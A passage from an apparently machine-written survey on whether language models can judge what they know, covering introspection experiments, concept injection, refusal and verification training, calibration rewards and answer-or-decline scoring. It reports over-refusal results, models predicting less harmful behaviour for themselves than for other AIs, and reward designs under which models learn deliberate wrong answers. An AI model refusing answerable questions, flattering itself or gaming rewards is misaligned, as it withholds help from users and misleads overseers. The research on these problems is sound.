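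The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. When the two models disagree, the outsider is right exactly when the other model is wrong, so signs that the outsider knows the answer mislead its probe about the other model. Part of the measured gap may come from this rather than from extra information in the model's own activations. Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that disagreements are harder questions on which activations behave differently, by arguing that this should weaken both probes equally. But the handicap affects only the outsider, so their reply doesn't remove it. The handicap exists only if the outsider's activations contain information specific to what the outsider knows, which is itself a kind of privileged information.

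The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. But familiarity accounts for much of what the probes detect. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

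All of this concerns activations, and a model may not use everything in them when it answers "do you know?" For example, in another area, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) put a "pain" state into models. The state changed the models' behaviour and a probe could detect it, but the models almost never reported it more often than in matched controls.

### What should count as introspection

The dispute about factual knowledge is part of a wider one about whether language models can introspect. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to definitions of introspection that require only a causal link between an internal state and an accurate report of it. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say whether they have a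 fever, but only by reading a thermometer that anyone else could read.

One proposed definition counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than any process that uses the same or less computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. An experiment applied this definition to sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote sentences at different temperatures and then judged whether the setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models.

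By this standard, a large model that answers "yes, I know" isn't introspecting if a small model can predict its success better than it can. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter predictor judged whether Llama 3 70B's answers were correct much better than Llama's own P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.849 against 0.584. But the predictor was trained on graded records of a model's past answers, which are arguably special knowledge, and Llama had no comparable training.

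Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add the stricter condition that the report must come from a representation *about* another internal state, not just from ordinary processing. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number crosses a threshold could be accurate without meeting this condition. The condition matters for testing whether a model monitors itself, but much less for a knowledge check, which could work well if the network began to recall the answer and reported how that went.

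Singh and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which models estimated how strongly they favoured a fact from their weights over a contradictory claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They trained simple classifiers that saw only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the network had processed them. The classifiers sorted cases into three levels with 48 to 57% accuracy, matching or beating the models' 42 to 54%, though the classifiers probably had more examples to learn from. Singh and colleagues suspect that the frequency of the names explains much of these results, in which case the models' success is no evidence of privileged access.

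### What models say about themselves in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour on nine tests of tendencies such as giving in to a user's pushback, breaking rules and lying under pressure. They scored the predictions by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship.

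Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves reached only 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" reached 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about their own behaviour reached 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour barely better than other models' behaviour (0.27 to 0.25). The models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. When they had only a description of the situation, their estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

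Only one of the nine tests resembles a knowledge check. In it, models predicted how their accuracy would vary across academic subjects. Their predictions correlated at 0.43 with the results, while the average of other models' measured accuracy correlated at 0.83. But the models' accuracy varied across subjects in such similar ways that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, leaving almost nothing for self-knowledge to add. This similarity hides any effect of self-knowledge, as it did on the full sets of Ashuach and colleagues. The test also concerns average accuracy in a subject, and a model that predicts this poorly could still recognise a particular fact it has learned.

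Studies that train models to predict their own behaviour also disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on the same behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in which the second model did just as well. However, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that models estimated their own output distributions better on average than other models could. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but not universal or reliable.

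### Concept injection

The most direct evidence for introspection comes from experiments that change a model's internal state and see whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a direction that represents bread.
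2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, and that some trials are controls.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about, while adding the direction to its activations.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning the word, and then identifies the right concept.

The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so an outsider who reads it can't know whether a concept was injected. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials and raised no false alarms in 100 controls. The injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But when the researchers injected concepts without explaining the procedure and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested it had noticed the concept.

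The models may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies at the most favourable layer, but it did not name the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". The questions also had to be chosen carefully, because at one of the settings that worked well, injections led the model to claim in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, although it reported injections into itself more often.

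Singh and colleagues added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. When they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they didn't reliably distinguish the two manipulations. The models may therefore be detecting an anomaly without identifying it as internal. Their reports still depend on internal states, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified network components that influence whether a model reports a change and where.

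Noticing that something is odd might be enough for a knowledge check, which only has to detect that recall isn't going normally. But these experiments inject concepts like bread, not the state of knowing or not knowing a fact. Ferrando and colleagues came closer by adding the direction for unknown names, which changed Gemma's answers about whether it knew a player. That direction mainly tracks how familiar a name is, though, and an outsider can estimate that too. So a verdict can depend on what happens inside the model even when a developer could get the same information from an outsider.

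### Testing a model's reasons

When a knowledge check asks for a reason along with the score, the model generates the reason like any other text, so an accurate score doesn't show that the reason is true. In one of Lindsey's examples, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept related to capital letters and described it as "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such descriptions may be made up even when the detection is genuine. The apples example is clearer, because the model correctly reports that something has happened but makes up what it was.

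Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, developed a test for explanations that can be adapted to such reasons. A model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the shares they predict correctly without and with the explanation, the score is

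(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores were between 11 and 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in all five families. This is some of the best evidence that models' statements about themselves contain information another model can't supply. But the advantage is small, and the cases involve weighing listed features such as age and cholesterol rather than recalling facts. Models with reasoning could also consult their reasoning text, though the Gemma models had none and still showed a 1.7-point advantage.

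Roughly 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2's answer was to let four men die, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, its answer was to swerve into the men.

Suppose a model gives itself a score of 0.8 on a question about a Victorian novel and gives as its reason that it knows the period's fiction well. A developer could have a second model predict which questions about similar novels the first will answer correctly. If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reason and 76% with it, the reason eliminates 20% of the errors (0.06/0.30). The developer could then repeat the test with a reason that a third model wrote for the same score. If that reason helps just as much, the original reflects what makes such questions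 easy or hard in general, and the user learns nothing from it about this particular model.

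## Can training make these judgements more accurate?

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would get wrong, to check its own drafts, or to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. These methods usually reduce wrong answers, but a model can give fewer wrong answers just by declining more often, without getting better at judging what it knows.

Park and colleagues use a measure from signal detection that separates the two effects. Let H be the share of a model's right answers for which it says it knows, and F the share of its wrong answers for which it also says so. Then

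d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching point on a bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84). A model that says yes for 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones has a d′ of 0.84. If training lowers these shares to 50% and 20%, the model is more cautious, but d′ is still 0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the verdicts carry no information, and Park and colleagues describe 1 as moderate.

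### Knowledge probing

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a basic recipe called knowledge probing. Despite the name, it is a way of making training data, not a check that runs before an answer:

1. Take a passage from the text the model learned from.
2. Have the model write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question, without the passage.
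4. Have the model mark the answers right or wrong, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have it rate how informative the answers are.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and use that as the training answer.

The aim is to teach the model to judge which facts it has already learned, without adding new ones. Training it to state facts it has never learned could teach it to make things up.

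Labels are easy to assign when a model is always right or always wrong, but many facts fall in between. Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, with these invented results:

| Question | Right answers | Label from a single answer | Label with a threshold of 0.5 | Llama 3's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Norway? | 10 of 10 | Answer | Answer | No refusal |
| In what year did the Tay Bridge collapse? | 5 of 10 | Either, with equal chance | Answer | No refusal |
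| What is the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation? | 0 of 10 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Refusal |

A threshold doesn't help much in the bridge example. If the model's true chance of being right is one half, it will get four or fewer answers right in 38% of such tests, and the label will be "I don't know". Two facts that the model recalls equally reliably can therefore get opposite labels. Llama 3's rule avoids training the model to refuse here, but it doesn't teach the model that its answer is unreliable.

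Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, found that borderline examples affect whether a model learns to decline. They trained Llama 3 8B on known and unknown questions from MMLU. When the known questions were the ones it answered most reliably, the trained model got 50% right and 7% wrong. When they were the ones it answered least reliably, it got 64% right and 25% wrong, so it had hardly learned to decline.

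### Grades instead of two labels

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* replaces the two labels with a score, the share of right answers in S samples. The score sets how strongly each example affects training:

weight = (S × score + 1) / (S + 1).

With ten samples (the paper uses five), the three questions get weights of 1, 0.55 and 0.09. Only examples with a score of zero train the model to express doubt, and their training text still contains the correct answer, followed by a special "I don't know" token. The trained model therefore still writes an answer and then flags it if necessary, and a developer can switch the flag off.

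The researchers compared this with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts training examples into known and unknown, using Llama 3.2 3B. The shares of right answers flagged come from the paper, and the rest of the table is calculated from its figures:

| Questions | Right answers flagged: two labels | Right answers flagged: graded | Wrong answers flagged: two labels | Wrong answers flagged: graded | d′: two labels | d′: graded |
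|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Medical | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Science | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The graded method flags far fewer right answers, the result the paper emphasises, but it also misses many more wrong ones. Most of the change comes from the model expressing doubt less often, but the rise in d′ suggests it also became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

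Part of the improvement comes from the labels alone. When all examples had equal weight, the model flagged 22% of its right answers to the general questions, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. Adding the graded weights lowered the share to 11%.

### Over-refusal and new subjects

A model that learns to decline questions may also decline some it could have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. Zhu and colleagues tried to limit this by using gradients, which show how a training example would change the model's weights. Their method picks the refusal examples that should most help the model decline questions it can't answer, and reduces the influence of those that would also make it decline questions it can.

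They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Version | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Untrained, with an "I don't know" option in the prompt | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
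| R-Tuning | 56.6 | 28.3 | 25.1 | 74.9 |
| GRAIT | 55.3 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 38.8 |

On TriviaQA, GRAIT was only slightly better than adding a sentence to the prompt, and on Natural Questions it was clearly worse. There it lost 46% of the model's right answers while removing only 35% of the wrong ones, so declining to answer at random would have worked better.

Learning to refuse can't be the only cause of the drop, because fine-tuning on ordinary TriviaQA answers, with no refusals, also cut the share of right answers on Natural Questions to 21%. The refusal training data may have made over-refusal worse, since it contained four unknown questions for every known one.

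Training transferred better on multiple-choice questions. After training on MMLU, the model's wrong answers on a separate science test fell from 19.5% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 80.6% to 70.2%. The prompt alone did worse on both measures, with 14.4% wrong and 65.3% right.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. Refusal examples that pushed the model harder to decline questions whose answers it didn't know generally also pushed it harder to decline questions whose answers it did know (correlation 0.886).

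### Training a model to verify its drafts

Chain-of-Verification has a model check its draft through separate prompts. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to do something similar in a single reply. They call the method VeriFY. Its training examples have these stages:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. A stronger model writes a verification question that approaches the same fact from another angle.
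3. The model answers that question without seeing its draft.
4. It answers the original question again, now with the verification question and answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question agree.
6. The example ends with the answer if they agree, and with a refusal if they don't.

For example, a model might write in its draft answer that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1881. When asked whether the bridge was still standing in 1880, it replies that a storm destroyed it in December 1879, then changes its answer to 1879. Because the two answers disagree, the training example ends in a refusal, even though the second answer is right.

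Training on this text in the usual way would reward the model for writing "1881". The researchers therefore leave false answers out of the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(token | all earlier text), summed only over stages that contain no false answer.

The false draft stays in the model's input, so the model can learn how to respond to a mistake without learning to make it.

The experiment used eight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, trained on TriviaQA questions. The table shows the results for two of them, as percentages of all questions. "Repeated sampling" is a comparison method without training, in which the system samples several answers and declines to answer if they disagree.

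| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before training | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Repeated sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 79.9 | 14.8 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| Repeated sampling | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 |

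Across the eight models, VeriFY cut wrong answers by 32 to 70% and lowered the share of right answers by 1 to 6 percentage points. (The abstract gives the cut in errors as 9.7 to 53.3%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) Knowledge probing usually removed more errors but lost many more right answers. By a rough calculation from the table, VeriFY's d′ is 0.1 to 0.3 higher for every model, so it does more than change how cautious the model is.

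VeriFY's advantage over repeated sampling is less clear. By the same calculation, VeriFY was better for six models, but repeated sampling was better for both Llama models. VeriFY looks worse for Llama 3.1 8B only because it declined to answer so often. It does need less computation, since the model writes one reply instead of several.

Leaving out the false answers improved the paper's combined score, which balances errors against lost answers, by only 0.5 to 1.8 points out of 100. In five of the eight models, it also led to more wrong answers than training on the full text, because the models declined to answer less often.

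On other sets of questions, VeriFY still kept more right answers than knowledge probing, but many of its answers were wrong. On Natural Questions, 64% of the answers Gemma 2 9B gave were right, up from 54% before training. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, 56% were right, almost the same as with repeated sampling.

The training examples also have to suit the model being trained. Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions after training on examples made with Qwen2.5 7B, but about 17% after training on examples from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A developer who replaces the underlying model will probably need to make new training examples.

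The same institute in Qatar has adopted the method for a larger system. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's 27-billion-parameter Arabic and English model uses self-verification examples, while the previous generation used knowledge probing.

VeriFY doesn't train the model on mistakes that verification fails to catch. The researchers kept an example only if the draft was right and the second answer agreed with it, or if the draft was wrong and the second answer disagreed. They discarded cases in which the model made the same mistake twice, so agreement in the training data always means that the answer is right.

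### Rewarding an accurate "yes" or "no"

Park and colleagues train the knowledge check itself. They ask each question in one conversation and "do you know?" in another, then give the model a joint reward:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, answering yes earns 2p on average and answering no earns 1, so yes has the higher average reward when p is above one half. The model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and then answering no, because that also earns 1. This strategy would have worked if training had rewarded only the accuracy of the verdicts.

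The usual training methods adjust weights by working backwards from a single output, which is awkward when the reward depends on two conversations. The researchers instead use an evolution strategy. They make many copies of the model, add random noise to each copy's weights, and test every copy on both questions. They then move the original weights towards the noise that earned above-average rewards:

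θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where θ stands for the weights, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's standardised reward, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step.

They trained on TriviaQA and tested on other questions from it:

| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Wrong after "yes", before | Wrong after "yes", after | Right after "no", before | Right after "no", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
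| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 54% | 36% | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 54% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 33% | 27% | 41% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 52% | 28% | 46% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 39% | 30% | 52% | 36% |

This is good evidence that training can improve discrimination. The trained models reached about the same d′ as the much larger GPT 5.2, which scored 0.94 without this training. But they still answered wrongly after roughly three in ten of their "yes" verdicts, so a developer couldn't rely on these verdicts alone.

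The models also improved on a prompt they hadn't trained on, which included an "I don't know" option. Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched its knowledge in 78% of cases, up from 60%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved less, from 60% to 67%.

In another test, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, then trained its judgement on TriviaQA only. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Because the events were invented, the model can't have relied on names it knew from earlier training. But it could have recognised questions from the lessons, since those covered only half of the questions and it got about half of them right. This may be another case of familiarity helping a model guess what it knows.

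### Accuracy or consistency?

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked more closely at what a model learns from this kind of training. They trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Each test used topics left out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

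The format makes it possible to calculate a model's accuracy without sampling. It is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the probabilities concentrate on one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

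Before training, the models stated their chance of being right as a percentage, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a linear probe at the end of each network and trained it together with small adjustments to the weights, much as in the original P(IK) work. The correlation rose to 0.73 on average and improved for every model and dataset.

Some of this jump may come from the change in format, because the first figure is for a number that the model wrote and the second is for a number read from inside the network. The prompt for the written estimates also had no worked examples and didn't use the usual chat format, which probably put the chat models at a disadvantage. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to state its confidence this well in words. The adjusted network can also no longer answer questions, so a developer would need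 to keep the original version to do that.

Accuracy and consistency often go together, but they can also be far apart. Here are four invented cases with four options each:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the right option | 1 | 1 |
| Picks the right option half the time and one wrong option otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks all four equally often | 0.25 | 0 |
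| Always picks the same wrong option | 0 | 1 |

In the last case, a score that follows accuracy would be close to 0, so the system would reject the answer, but one that follows consistency would be close to 1, the same as for a fact the model knows perfectly.

On medical topics left out of training, the scores from Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high scores to many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

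Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The researchers had held out only easy multiplication, which closely resembles the harder multiplication and easy addition in the training set. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, the scores followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, the scores followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to those in training.

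The order in which the models learned also supports this conclusion. They learned to follow consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical sets, they came to predict accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but this didn't extend to new topics. They seem to have memorized which training questions they get wrong.

The researchers also checked whether the probe was just copying the answer probabilities, which the network computes from its final layer. They moved the probe to the middle of the network and retrained everything. The average correlation between the probe's scores and accuracy fell to 0.55, but the scores still followed consistency. The closer match with accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

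Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge because it is a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy on familiar topics to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't establish privileged access, since they didn't test whether another model could predict consistency as well as the model itself.

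Their explanation for the errors is convincing. Training text contains false statements, and a model may learn them as firmly as true ones because it has no separate access to the truth. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that training a model to decline to answer worked poorly for errors based on a strong association.

A check that follows consistency is still useful, because a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is high and a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. The study covers only multiple-choice questions that small models answered without reasoning, so results may differ for larger models or open questions. But a check trained on one subject and used on another will probably catch inconsistent errors better than consistent ones.

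### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers, and adjusts its weights to make the highly rewarded ones more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing always pays. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR that avoids this by having the model state a confidence c along with its answer, and rewarding both. A common version of the reward is

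correct − (c − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of being right, p. That maximum is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

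The reward for correct answers and the penalty for inaccurate confidence have to be in balance. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how a badly designed reward can encourage deliberate mistakes. Suppose a developer doubles the penalty. An honest answer then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that it's right. For a question the model gets right 30% of the time, that is −0.12. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues prove that a deliberate mistake can't earn more than an honest answer if the penalty has a weight of 1 or less. In their experiments, models learned to make deliberate mistakes on some questions under badly designed rewards, but not under rewards that met their conditions.

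*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the formula above from the user's point of view. Suppose a user wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Averaging a scaled version of this reward over all possible thresholds gives the formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model states about its reasoning.

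These proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but they don't show that a model will learn it. Yax and colleagues also used a penalty that is lowest when the prediction equals the true accuracy, and their models' predictions still tracked how consistent the answers were on unfamiliar topics. Reinforcement learning might do better, since Tan and colleagues cite evidence that it usually carries over to new material better than training on fixed examples. To find out, researchers would need to test reinforcement learning on unfamiliar subjects and count the wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

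### Rewards from activations

All of these rewards depend on knowing which answers are right, which takes a lot of work for long texts. *Features as Rewards*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, uses probes to supply the reward instead. Gemini 2.5 first used web search to label Gemma 3 12B's claims as true or false. The researchers then trained probes on these labels to find doubtful claims in Gemma's text. When the probes flag a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction, which other probes score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring corrections and retractions more likely.

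Training on a probe's score could teach a model to change its activations instead of its behaviour. To prevent this, the researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The probes worked equally well on the trained model, which suggests that its activations still carried the same information.

On 999 new prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. According to Goodfire's breakdown, about 12.5 points came from fixing individual claims and 35 from the effect of those fixes on the text that followed. Only 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. The same kind of interruptions reduced hallucinations in later text by about 25 points even with the untrained model, so much of the benefit came from monitoring the model as it wrote.

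The method is cheap, though. About 360 steps of training cost about $2,500, and Goodfire estimates that the same budget would have paid for only three to five steps if Gemini with web search had judged every correction. A developer could use the savings to train on more subjects, but would still need a separate source of facts to check whether the probes miss false claims the model holds firmly.

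## What should follow from the check: answering, searching or declining?

After a knowledge check, the system can let the model answer, search for documents or decline. The best choice depends on how likely the model is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much time and other resources a search would take.

### The rule for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns

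p − (1 − p)c

points on average. This is above zero when

p > c / (1 + c),

so the system should answer above that threshold and decline below it. The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 0.75 if it loses 3 and 0.9 if it loses 9.

The developer has to choose c for the application. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an updated version of their earlier paper). In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't say how much worse a wrong answer is.

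The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose c is 3 and the model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. It will answer because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.75, but it will lose an average of 0.6 points per answer (0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

If the system can also search, the threshold changes. Let q be the chance of a right answer after a search, and k the cost of the search in points. Searching then earns q − (1 − q)c − k on average, and answering from memory is better than searching only when

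p > q − k / (1 + c).

With q = 0.9, k = 0.2 and c = 3, the system should answer from memory only above 0.85, so it should rely on memory less than a system that can only decline. If c is 9, searching loses 0.2 points on average, and declining is better unless the model is more than 90% sure. (A real system could also decline after a search that finds nothing useful, which would make searching more attractive.)

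### A check on 1,000 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and gets the other 400 wrong whenever it answers. The check says yes to 90% of the known questions and 40% of the unknown ones:

| | Check says yes | Check says no |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 540 | 60 |
| Unknown | 160 | 240 |

A system that answers only when the check returns "yes" answers 700 questions and gets 160 of them wrong, or 23%. Without the check, it would answer all 1,000 and get 40% wrong. But with the check, the user doesn't get 60 facts that the model knows.

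Whether this is a good exchange depends on c. The table gives the total points:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Answer everything | Answer only after "yes" | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 540 | 0 |
| 1 | 200 | 380 | 0 |
| 3 | −600 | 60 | 0 |
| 9 | −3,000 | −900 | 0 |

These totals are consistent with the rule. After a "yes", the model is right 77% of the time, just above the threshold for c = 3 but well below the threshold for c = 9. After a "no", it is right 20% of the time, so answering would raise the expected score only if a wrong answer lost less than a quarter of a point.

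The system could also search for answers to the 300 questions that fail the check. If a search leads to a right answer 80% of the time, whatever the question, the system gets 540 + 240 = 780 right. Searching for all 1,000 answers would get 800 right, so using the check avoids 700 searches but gives 20 fewer right answers. The difference is small because searching on the 700 questions that passed would correct 128 wrong answers but also spoil 108 right ones. In practice, searching would probably spoil fewer of the answers the model knows well.

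### Tests that reward guessing

If a wrong answer loses no points, the threshold is zero and the best strategy is to answer every question. Most tests of language models work this way. Kalai and colleagues (2025) compare them to school exams in which a blank earns no more than a mistake. A student who isn't sure does best to write something specific, like "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". They imagine a Model A that always signals when it is uncertain and a similar Model B that guesses instead. Model B gets the higher score because some of its guesses are right.

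Developers use accuracy scores to choose training data and methods, which favours models that guess. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

The 2026 paper tests whether this scoring would also discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucinations. The method is simple: the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines. Kalai and colleagues tried it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from late 2025. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores:

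| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the method | Wrong, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The method lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improved all four models' scores when each error carried a one-point penalty.

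The paper proposes giving the model an "open rubric", which sets out how a test will score errors. The experiment expressed the penalty for errors as partial credit for declining, which leads to the same threshold for answering. If declining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Telling the models about a penalty equivalent to one point raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. The other two models improved less.

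According to OpenAI's article on the 2025 paper, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, so guessing will still matter as models become more accurate. People rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something, so a model that declines well under an open rubric might not do so in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that their scoring has no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

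The experiment has a weakness. The paper reports that open rubrics favour the method even when errors carry no penalty, but for that case the researchers changed the method to pick the better of the two answers and never decline. The results also show which methods would score higher under new rules, but not whether developers would then train different models. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for errors, offers some indirect support, because its best score rose sharply in about a year. But accuracy also rose a lot in that time, and the questions changed.

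Better incentives also don't give a model the information it needs to decline well. A model that repeats the same wrong answer with full confidence will still answer even when the test penalises errors.

### Training a model to decide when to search

*AdaSearch* separates the decision to search from the answer, and trains each one. The training has three steps:

1. The model practises answering questions both from memory and with a search engine. It earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
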